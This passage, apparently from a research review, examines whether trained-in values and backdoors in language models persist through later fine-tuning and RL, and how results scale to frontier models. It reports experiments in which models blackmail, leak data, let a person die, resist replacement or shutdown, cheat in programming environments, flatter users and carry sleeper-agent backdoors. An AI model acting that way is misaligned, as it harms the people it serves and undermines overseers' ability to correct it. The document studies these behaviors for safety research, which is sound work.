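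Those figures describe models before RL. To test whether the benefit would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model (Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models). One had only generic SFT. The other three were trained on the constitution documents first, followed by generic SFT, SFT on harmless behavior, or SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL in environments that reward harmlessness. The document-trained models kept their advantage in the blackmail-style scenarios, in tests on the constitution and in an automated alignment assessment.

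This RL was congruent, meaning that it rewarded the kind of conduct the constitution describes, and the version without the documents also behaved better as the RL went on. The researchers chose these environments because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment. They are a good test of whether the documents add anything to ordinary safety training, since RL might have brought every model to the same level, but a much weaker test of durability.

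Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat in environments that reward cheating, and they say that developers still need rewards consistent with the constitution. They also report that RL that agreed with the earlier document training improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions about alignment.

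Another of their observations suggests how such an implant could weaken without the model forgetting it. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, behaved much worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Even after constitution training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in the larger Claude Opus 4.5. If a character is partly tied to a name, later training that rarely involves the name could leave the character intact but inactive, like a backdoor without its trigger.

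### Why the disagreement is not evidence about size

In the OpenAI and Anthropic results, an implant seems to have faded in one model and lasted in another. We can't tell which model was larger, because OpenAI's post describes its model only as similar to o4-mini and Anthropic's identifies its models by class. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, though they saw improvements in every production model from Opus 4.5 onward.

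The difference in rewards is the most obvious alternative to size as an explanation. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. If both companies had trained the same model on the same candor documents, and one then rewarded frank feedback while the other rewarded working code, the first company's model would probably be more candid in a later test, even though both models were the same size.

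The documents differed too. OpenAI's showed many fictional AI systems choosing between two actions, while Anthropic's described Claude by name, explained the reasons behind its values, and included stories that narrate a character's thinking as it decides what to do. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since Anthropic's researchers found that as little as 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misaligned behavior. That is about 4% of the text OpenAI used for each model.

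The companies' results agree more in the one scenario that both used, a blackmail test that OpenAI lightly adapted from Anthropic's. It was one of two chat tests in OpenAI's experiment where the documents made a substantial difference. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents, and both compared well with the model trained on none. It was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's models did not improve during RL. In Anthropic's experiment, RL that rewarded harmlessness improved even the model without the documents. Both findings make sense if the documents help in this scenario and RL helps only when its reward is relevant. The companies' conclusions differ mostly because OpenAI gave more weight to a wide range of other tests.

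OpenAI's experiment also raises a doubt about Anthropic's, because Kutasov and colleagues had no comparison model trained on stories of badly behaved AI. Some of the drop from 65% to 19% might not be due to the good behavior in the documents, although Anthropic's documents differ enough from OpenAI's that this is uncertain.

If size explains part of the contrast between these studies, it more likely affected how strongly the models took up the documents than how long the effect lasted. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. The fiction totaled 881 million tokens but worked far less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. One explanation they offer is that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't easily apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's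 models, presumably more capable, improved after training on a small fraction of that much text. But Anthropic's stories were also better suited to the purpose, because the researchers wrote them to show good reasoning, while much of the rewritten novels was plot and scenery. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence of a link between size and uptake.

A fair test would train models of several sizes from one family on the same documents, then give separate copies of each model neutral, congruent or opposing RL. If the copies differed far more by reward than by size, the reward would better explain the two companies' results.

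### Documents that explain later demonstrations

A model spec is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. Demonstrations often fit several such accounts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents could determine which of these accounts a model learns from the demonstrations.

The first experiment was a toy example in which two copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One set explained them by a preference for affordable things, and the other by pro-American values. Both copies then had identical SFT on conversations that expressed those cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy also preferred affordable art and transportation, while the second favored pro-American positions on political questions.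 The SFT was consistent with both sets of documents, and it strengthened whichever value the documents had used to explain the cheese preferences.

In a more serious test, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on a spec that draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to discourage self-preservation. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the models on ordinary conversations that reflected the spec. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions as email agents facing replacement. The third column shows the results of SFT on examples that included written reasoning, without earlier training on documents.

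| Model | Original | SFT with reasoning only | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter results can't be compared because they come from different model families and measure different things. A shift in taste from cheese to art has no equivalent in the email scenarios. Results also vary between models of the same size: SFT with reasoning lowered the rate of harmful actions by 20 points in one 32-billion-parameter model and 40 in the other. A researcher who saw a difference like that between an 8-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model could easily attribute it to size.

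Li and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. The document-trained models did better throughout. On Qwen2.5, they needed about 40 times fewer examples to match models without the documents. On Qwen3, though, SFT with reasoning eventually brought models without the documents to the same near-zero rate of harmful actions. The researchers say this might mean that document training stops helping when there is a very large amount of reasoning post-training. It might also mean that the test had become too easy, since both rates were close to zero. Either way, these results are better evidence of how much the documents help than of how durable their effect is.

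Explaining the reasons for rules in training documents may still help the trained behavior last longer under opposing training. After training on a spec that only stated rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. When the spec also explained the reasons for the rules, that fell to 2%. The character-trained models in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment gave way to opposing RL largely through similar reasoning, concluding that the rules did not apply. However, Li and colleagues did not test their Qwen2.5 models under opposing rewards.

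### How much neutral fine-tuning washes out

Li and colleagues released two versions of Qwen3-32B, one trained on the documents and then with SFT, the other with SFT alone. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, gave both versions more SFT on generic instructions unrelated to the spec. They measured how far the average rate of two serious harms in the email scenarios, leaking data and letting a person die, rose back toward the original model's rate.

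At its worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88% of the improvement, while the version with the documents had lost 39%. Each curve comes from a single training run, and the researchers treat the curves as strong evidence of the direction but not of the exact amounts.

These percentages differ from one minus the retained share, because the original model did not get the extra SFT. The difference is probably small, since the original Qwen3-32B wrote the answers in the new training data, and a model shouldn't change much when it trains on answers like its own. But those answers also make the later training less neutral than it sounds. Although the instructions were unrelated to the spec, every answer showed how the model reasoned before it was trained on the spec. Training on them could pull the model back toward its original reasoning, including in the email scenarios. The models'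 scores on a difficult science test, which the earlier SFT had lowered, recovered at the same time.

The comparison also doesn't show why the documents helped. The document-trained version had more implant training in total, and its behavior may have lasted longer for that reason alone. To show that the documents themselves protected the behavior, researchers would need to compare it with a version trained on extra demonstrations instead of documents, with the behavior equally strong at the start.

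Other training choices mattered at least as much. Both versions carried the implant in a LoRA add-on, which the researchers then continued to train. When they instead took one implanted model and trained a new add-on or all of the parameters, less of the behavior eroded. How durable a model appeared could therefore depend on which parameters the later training updated.

Order made an even larger difference. When the researchers mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own generic answers into the SFT that implanted the behavior, the final rate of serious harms was about 4%. In a separate run, they trained on the same kind of answers only after the implant, and the rate was 41%, about the same as for the original model. The runs were not a matched pair, so the exact difference is uncertain, but changing the order moved a model of fixed size across nearly the whole range between a full implant and none.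 If larger models in a size sweep happened to get a different mix, the results could show a convincing but false trend.

Measurement errors could easily be as large as the gaps between neighboring model sizes. The researchers found that an earlier automated grader had reported about twice the true number of deaths, and that the size of the error varied by model. In another comparison, a gap of 8.3 percentage points shrank to 0.2 when they evaluated both models in the same session.

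### Which stage sets a model's values

If RL normally does little to a model's values, an implant that survives it may not be especially durable. According to de la Fuente and Conmy, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that many safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT rather than from later RL, and *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result. If other developers' pipelines work the same way, the candor would be most at risk during the SFT that follows the document training, which fits the large losses in the Qwen3-32B experiment. But these findings reflect what current RL rewards, and RL that rewarded flattery could have a quite different effect.

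RL can change a model's conduct when the reward targets that conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, describe an OpenAI experiment that used RL to instill traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with no document training beforehand. Ninety-five percent of the RL data was standard, and the rest consisted of realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for these traits. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests than a model given the same amount of RL on standard data alone, and its average score across all 53 was about 9 percentage points higher.

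The researchers also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, so the conversations had little effect without the original reward. This supports the view that OpenAI's and Anthropic's document experiments came out differently at least partly because their RL rewarded different things.

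Jagadeesh and colleagues then applied opposing SFT by fine-tuning the model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not been through RL. The table shows how much each model's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Without RL | After RL on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
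| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behavior | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The RL gave only modest protection on health, the subject the bad advice targeted directly. It mostly limited how far the damage spread to other subjects. In the candor example, a model with this kind of training might still learn to flatter users about their business plans but be less likely to flatter them about everything else.

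In *Alignment Pretraining*, aligned documents gave no consistent protection against opposing SFT on bad medical advice. The two studies used different controls, however, so comparing them doesn't establish that RL implants a character more firmly than documents do. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, which isolates the effect of the documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a model that had been through RL with one that hadn't, and they note that a large amount of any RL might have had the same effect. The missing control is a model given standard RL and then trained on the same bad medical advice. They did have a model with standard RL, which they used when they tried to corrupt the models through prompts. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered that model's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits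 fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait training therefore gave some protection against harmful instructions, but whether it protects against harmful training remains uncertain.

SFT on bad advice is also a different threat from RL that rewards it, since RL can reinforce only what the model already produces. Khursheed and colleagues tested RL that directly opposed the implant, and found that the implant delayed the harmful behavior without lowering its final level. This matches the limit Kutasov and colleagues put on their own result. But the experiment used only one model size, 20 billion parameters, so it can't show whether a larger model would have taken longer to adopt the rewarded behavior or found it sooner.

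## How far results from small open models carry over to frontier systems

Khursheed and colleagues say they can't claim that their results hold for much larger models. The same caution applies to nearly every experiment with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Frontier systems, the most capable models at a given time, take far more computing power to train. Their developers also train them differently, and those differences could matter more than size.

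### The gap in computing power

Frontier developers seldom publish parameter counts, so the best available comparison uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For pretraining, a common approximation is

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Training on each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The table compares a few models with xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training Grok 4 took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations.

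| Model | Basis | Operations | Grok 4 took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Formula | $2.3\times10^{22}$ | 22,000 times as many |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Formula | $7.2\times10^{23}$ | 690 times as many |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Formula | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | 80 times as many |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Epoch AI | $3.4\times10^{25}$ | 15 times as many |
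| Claude Opus 4 | Epoch AI | $1.5\times10^{26}$ | 3 times as many |

The first row shows the model that Tice and colleagues pretrained. The next two rows assume 15 trillion tokens, and half as many would double the gap. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number is probably between $5\times10^{25}$ and $2\times10^{26}$.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model used about 9 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter one, and Grok 4 used 80 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model. The second gap is twice as large as the first on a logarithmic scale, so extending a trend from the two Llama models to Grok 4 means extrapolating well beyond the measured range.

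The gap to the newest models is probably larger still. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) listed Grok 4 as the largest model in September 2025, and a year later Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A model on that trend one year after Grok 4 would have taken about $2.5\times10^{27}$ operations to train. An outside guess for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, is about $10^{27}$ operations, based only on how much computing power the company seems to have.

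Parameter count can be a misleading measure of size even among open models. GLM-4.5-Air, the 110-billion-parameter model in the study by Baines and colleagues, is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It stores about four times as many parameters as their 27-billion-parameter Gemma model but does less computation per token. If size protects an implant by giving the model room to store both old and new behavior, stored parameters are the relevant measure. If the benefit comes from more computation, GLM-4.5-Air is not the largest model in that comparison.

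### Differences besides size

Small experiments use much less RL than frontier training does. Khursheed and colleagues' RL on math-problem requests lasted 120 steps, and Tice and colleagues used no RL at all. If an implant erodes a little with every step, these experiments make it look more durable than it would be in a frontier company's training. But small experiments also apply opposing rewards in an unusually large share of training. The math-problem trigger appeared in half of each training batch, and in the programming experiment the model could cheat in every environment. A company that accidentally rewards flattery in a few of its environments applies much weaker pressure, so these experiments could also make an implant look too fragile.

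The type of later training matters too. Baines and colleagues mostly used SFT to bring out the charter of fairness rules that their documents had taught, but they also tried RL on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. In both cases, the training examples were equally consistent with following the charter and with choosing the cheapest crew. After SFT, the charter-midtrained model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than its control. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Experiments that use only SFT may therefore overstate how much documents can influence behavior in a pipeline that relies on RL.

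Earlier safety training can make an implanted behavior look durable when the model would have behaved that way anyway. Before any character training, gpt-oss-20b already refused ordinary harmful requests, so the rule against harm could not improve those answers. Khursheed and colleagues added two arbitrary preferences that the model lacked, one for a list of cheeses popular in America and one for America in general. After character training, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. Later RL often eroded the preference for America, even when the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the constitution, while the preference for the cheeses mostly survived. The documents, the model and the later training were the same for both preferences, so a study of only one would have given a misleading picture of how well document training lasts.

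In an experiment on candor, a small model with little safety training might lose the trait while a frontier model would keep it, because the frontier developer's other training also encourages honesty. A control model with the same safety training would reveal this effect, but outsiders can't build one for a frontier model.

Like the amount of RL, the size of the implant relative to pretraining could make implants in small models look too durable. Tice and colleagues' documents made up about 1% of the training text. The same share of 15 trillion tokens would be 150 billion tokens, 150 times the largest amount that Baines and colleagues used. If durability depends on the share, as Ji and colleagues' theory implies, a frontier developer would need a very large corpus to get the same durability. If it depends on the number of documents, as uptake did in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments,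 this bias disappears.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues for the claim that behaviors learned in pretraining are far more robust than fine-tuned ones, which seems to favor implanting character early. But in Ji and colleagues' theory, this robustness depends on the amount of data, not its timing. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that a larger set of character documents may not help much. In all three of their larger models, changing a small part of the later fine-tuning data shifted behavior more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

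A less obvious difference is who wrote the training data. Researchers often train small open models on examples written by a strong commercial model. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. The original model scored 73–74% on a difficult science test. It scored 67–69% after training on answers it had rewritten itself, but only 57–60% when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 had rewritten them. However, the answers rewritten by GPT-4.1 instilled the traits more strongly.

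An implant of that kind may be strong at first but fade quickly when the model is later trained on its own answers, as in the Qwen3-32B experiment. The implant might fade less if a lab uses data closer to its model's own style.

Heavy implant training can also damage a model in ways that affect the measurements. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes open models that begin their reasoning with meaningless fragments or repeat their training documents in unrelated tasks. One model, trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, began writing about PRISM-4 and its opaque answers when asked only to "imagine a world". A grader might mistake such recitation for a strong implanted disposition, and if later training merely stopped the recitation, the disposition would appear to have weakened.

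### How training choices change persistence

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. Model organisms often stop misbehaving after training unrelated to it. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that this can happen to smaller sleeper agents.

In one extreme case, a large model was just as fragile. Researchers trained a LoRA add-on for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 43,000 examples of obeying hidden instructions encoded in the prompt. The model obeyed in about 82% of tests, but in only about 8% after further training on 500 ordinary instruction-following examples. It might have lost the ability to decode the instructions, so the researchers also tested a model trained on a much simpler rule, never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 ordinary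 examples, that model said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

They also tried a model that other researchers had trained on synthetic documents to flatter users, which is close to the reverse of the candor example. It flattered the user in 22 of 25 replies. After training meant to make it admit its mistakes, it no longer flattered the user at all, and training on ordinary instruction examples had a very similar effect. But the training on admitting mistakes also made the replies extremely short. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the model had previously praised the question at length, but after this training it gave only a year, which was wrong. Replies that short have no room for flattery, so we can learn little from them about whether the disposition is gone.

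The Llama sleeper-agent replication trained 15 backdoors into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then gave it pirate SFT. Backdoors implanted by updating all of the parameters lasted longer than those in a LoRA add-on, and larger add-ons did better than smaller ones. If this holds for character training, experiments with small add-ons underestimate how long an implant lasts when a lab updates every parameter. However, De la Fuente and Conmy found that the two kinds of implant survived similar neutral training about equally well in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their add-ons may have been large enough to remove the difference, or the difference may apply to backdoors and not to broader dispositions.

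Other choices had no consistent effect. Longer implant training made backdoors last longer in the 70-billion-parameter models, but past a certain point it didn't help in the 8-billion-parameter one. The training algorithm that seemed to protect one of the earlier 70-billion-parameter implants did not protect these backdoors. Some backdoors survived even in an add-on, while others faded even after full training. The researchers found no clear way to predict which would last.

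They also tested a wider range of model sizes, since their earlier comparison had covered only two. They implanted two of the backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, then tried to remove the backdoors with pirate SFT. At a learning rate of 0.00003 for both stages, larger models mostly kept them better. At 0.00005, the effect of size disappeared.

Raising the learning rate by less than a factor of two, well within the range researchers choose from, was enough to remove the trend with model size. This is probably the most useful result available on whether small-model trends extend to frontier systems. Frontier developers don't publish their learning rates, so outsiders can't tell which of the two results applies to their models. The learning-rate sweep covered only two backdoors and one kind of later training, and the researchers who ran it remain unsure whether size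 matters for resistance to supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### The same data in different models

The most direct test of whether a result carries over is to train a small open model and a frontier model on the same data. OpenAI came closest to this when it reused Tice and colleagues' documents. The effect on the original multiple-choice questions kept its direction but shrank, though the added reasoning training could explain the smaller effect as easily as size could. OpenAI's model was also similar to o4-mini, so it was not among the largest of its time.

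Baines and colleagues trained models with 12, 27 and 110 billion stored parameters on the same charter and fine-tuning examples. At every size, the documents influenced behavior when the later examples fitted both policies, and a small share of conflicting examples weakened or reversed that influence. Midtraining on the documents also raised compliance with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, but the increase varied a lot between models. Compliance rose from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. The larger model gained about three times as many percentage points, though it also comes from a different family.

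The experiment with an invented programming language gave a more discouraging result. Four of the language's eight rules appeared in both the documents and the later fine-tuning, and the other four appeared only in the documents. As fine-tuning went on, models of all three sizes followed the demonstrated rules more often and the omitted rules less often. None of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the omitted rules, so later training that was consistent with the documents still weakened part of what they had taught. A company could run into the same problem if it described ten traits in documents and then demonstrated only five of them in fine-tuning.

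Researchers need to know how much results vary between models of the same size before they attribute a difference to size. De la Fuente and Conmy repeated Li and colleagues' SFT on Qwen3-32B with nearly the same data. The original model and the repeats let a person die in the email scenarios at about the same rate, around 5%. But the original leaked data in 14.7% of tests (20.0% in another evaluation session) and the repeats in at most 1.3%, a gap of more than 13 percentage points between models of the same size.

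### What has been measured

The table lists the widest comparisons of model size for each combination of implant and later training. Where nobody seems to have compared sizes, it gives the size of a single model or marks the combination as a gap.

| Implant | Later training | Billions of parameters | Number of sizes | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Neutral SFT | 1.5–72 | Several | Follow-up to the Llama replication |
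| Backdoor | Safety RL | Anthropic models | Several | Original sleeper agents |
| Backdoor | Opposing SFT | 0.5–7 | 4 | *Sleeper Agents* replication |
| Backdoor | Opposing RL | **Gap** | **Gap** | – |
| Demonstrated behavior | Neutral SFT or RL | **Gap** | **Gap** | – |
| Demonstrated behavior | Opposing SFT | 0.5–7 | 3 | Ji and colleagues |
| Demonstrated behavior | Opposing SFT | 1.5–72 | 24 models | Bowen and colleagues |
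| Demonstrated behavior | Opposing RL | **Gap** | **Gap** | – |
| Character documents | Neutral SFT | 32 | 1 | de la Fuente and Conmy |
| Character documents | Neutral RL | Similar to o4-mini | 1 | OpenAI |
| Character documents | Congruent RL | Haiku-class | 1 | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Character documents | Opposing SFT | 12–110 | 3 | Baines and colleagues |
| Character documents | Opposing RL | 20 | 1 | Khursheed and colleagues |

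A gap in the table means that there seems to be no size sweep for that combination, though the combination itself may have been tried. Khursheed and colleagues describe an experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026), who used SFT to train models to favor, oppose or be neutral about cheating, then used RL to reward cheating. They also mention work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later RL for general abilities. Neither account compares model sizes.

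No published size sweep appears to cover the last row, the candor example. The closest available evidence is the comparison by Baines and colleagues, which has the right kind of implant but uses SFT, so its results may not carry over to RL.

Even the rows with several model sizes mostly lack the data needed to calculate the retained share. Baines and colleagues trained a control at every size, but they couldn't measure the charter's effect on crew assignments before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning also taught the models to do the task. They also trained most of their models only once. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Bowen and colleagues had a control without the earlier disposition.

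### An experiment that would fill the gap

The missing experiment could test candor. It needs one model family with at least four sizes, such as Qwen2.5 with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Much smaller models may not be worth including, since Baines and colleagues' documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model. At each size, the researchers would train one copy on the candor documents and a control copy on the same amount of unrelated text.

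The researchers would then match the strength of the implanted candor across models. During document training, they could save each model at several points and keep the version whose candor exceeds its control's by, say, 60 points. Larger models would probably reach that margin after fewer documents, so the sizes would differ in how much document training they had received. A second set of models trained on equal numbers of documents would show whether that difference affects the results. The researchers would also need to check that all the models flatter users about equally often before RL begins, because RL can only reinforce flattery that occurs.

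Next, the researchers would train every model with RL that rewards flattery on some share of the prompts, while the rest are neutral. Shares of 2%, 10% and 50% would cover the range between an occasional mistake in the rewards and the concentrated pressure that Khursheed and colleagues applied. The researchers would measure candor at many points during RL, since the curves for different model sizes could cross.

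Larger models may learn faster in general, and this needs to be separated from any effect of size on the conflict between earlier and later training. Researchers could reward an unrelated habit, such as putting the final answer in a box, and record how quickly models of each size learn it. Comparing the models after the same number of training steps would show what a developer would see. To test whether size affects the conflict itself, researchers could compare them at the points where they have learned the boxing habit equally well. Each comparison should cover at least two learning rates, given the results of the Qwen2.5 backdoor sweep.

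The number of runs depends on how much the retained share varies between repetitions. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between repetitions, or seeds, and $\delta$ the difference between two sizes that the experiment should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each combination of size and reward share needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

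runs. To detect a difference of 0.10 in retained share when $\sigma$ is also 0.10 takes about 16. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, it takes about 4, although the approximation is too optimistic for such small samples and 5 or 6 would be safer.

Four model sizes and three reward shares make 12 combinations. Each run takes two rounds of RL, one for the implanted model and one for its control, so 16 runs per combination add up to 384 rounds, and 4 runs per combination add up to 96.

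A strong implant makes the experiment cheaper, because a small initial gap $G$ between the implanted model and its control magnifies the noise in the retained share. If each model's final candor rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, and the initial gap is known precisely, then

$$\sigma \approx \frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{G}$$

With $s = 0.05$ and an initial gap of 50 points, $\sigma$ is about 0.14, and detecting the same difference of 0.10 takes 32 runs per combination. With a gap of 80 points, $\sigma$ is about 0.09, and 13 runs are enough.

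Fitting a trend to all four sizes could save many more runs, but only if the effect is large. Suppose the retained share changes by the same amount with each step up in size. If it changes by 0.10 per step, or 0.30 from the smallest model to the largest, two runs per combination would be enough to detect the trend at a single reward share. If it changes by only 0.10 in total, detecting the trend takes about 15 runs, hardly fewer than comparing the smallest and largest models directly.

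The repetitions have to include the document training. Khursheed and colleagues ran character training only once for each constitution and repeated just the later RL. Sixteen RL runs on the same implanted model would measure the variation in RL very well, but not how much implants differ from one another.

The grading should also be equally reliable at every model size. When Khursheed and colleagues used other language models to look for cheating on realistic programming tasks, the graders caught fewer of the character-trained model's cheats than of the original model's. If larger models flattered users more subtly, a grader might miss more of the flattery and overstate how candid those models had remained. Human ratings of a sample of responses from each model size would help detect this.

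Implanting the candor in a 72-billion-parameter model by training it on 190 million tokens of documents, the amount in Baines and colleagues' main experiment, would take about $8\times10^{19}$ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining compute for a model of that size. The hundreds of rounds of RL would take most of the experiment's compute. Even including the RL, the largest model would have taken well under a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. Only a frontier developer could extend the comparison to its own largest models, but given the small-model results, it might need just a few runs to check whether the trend continues.
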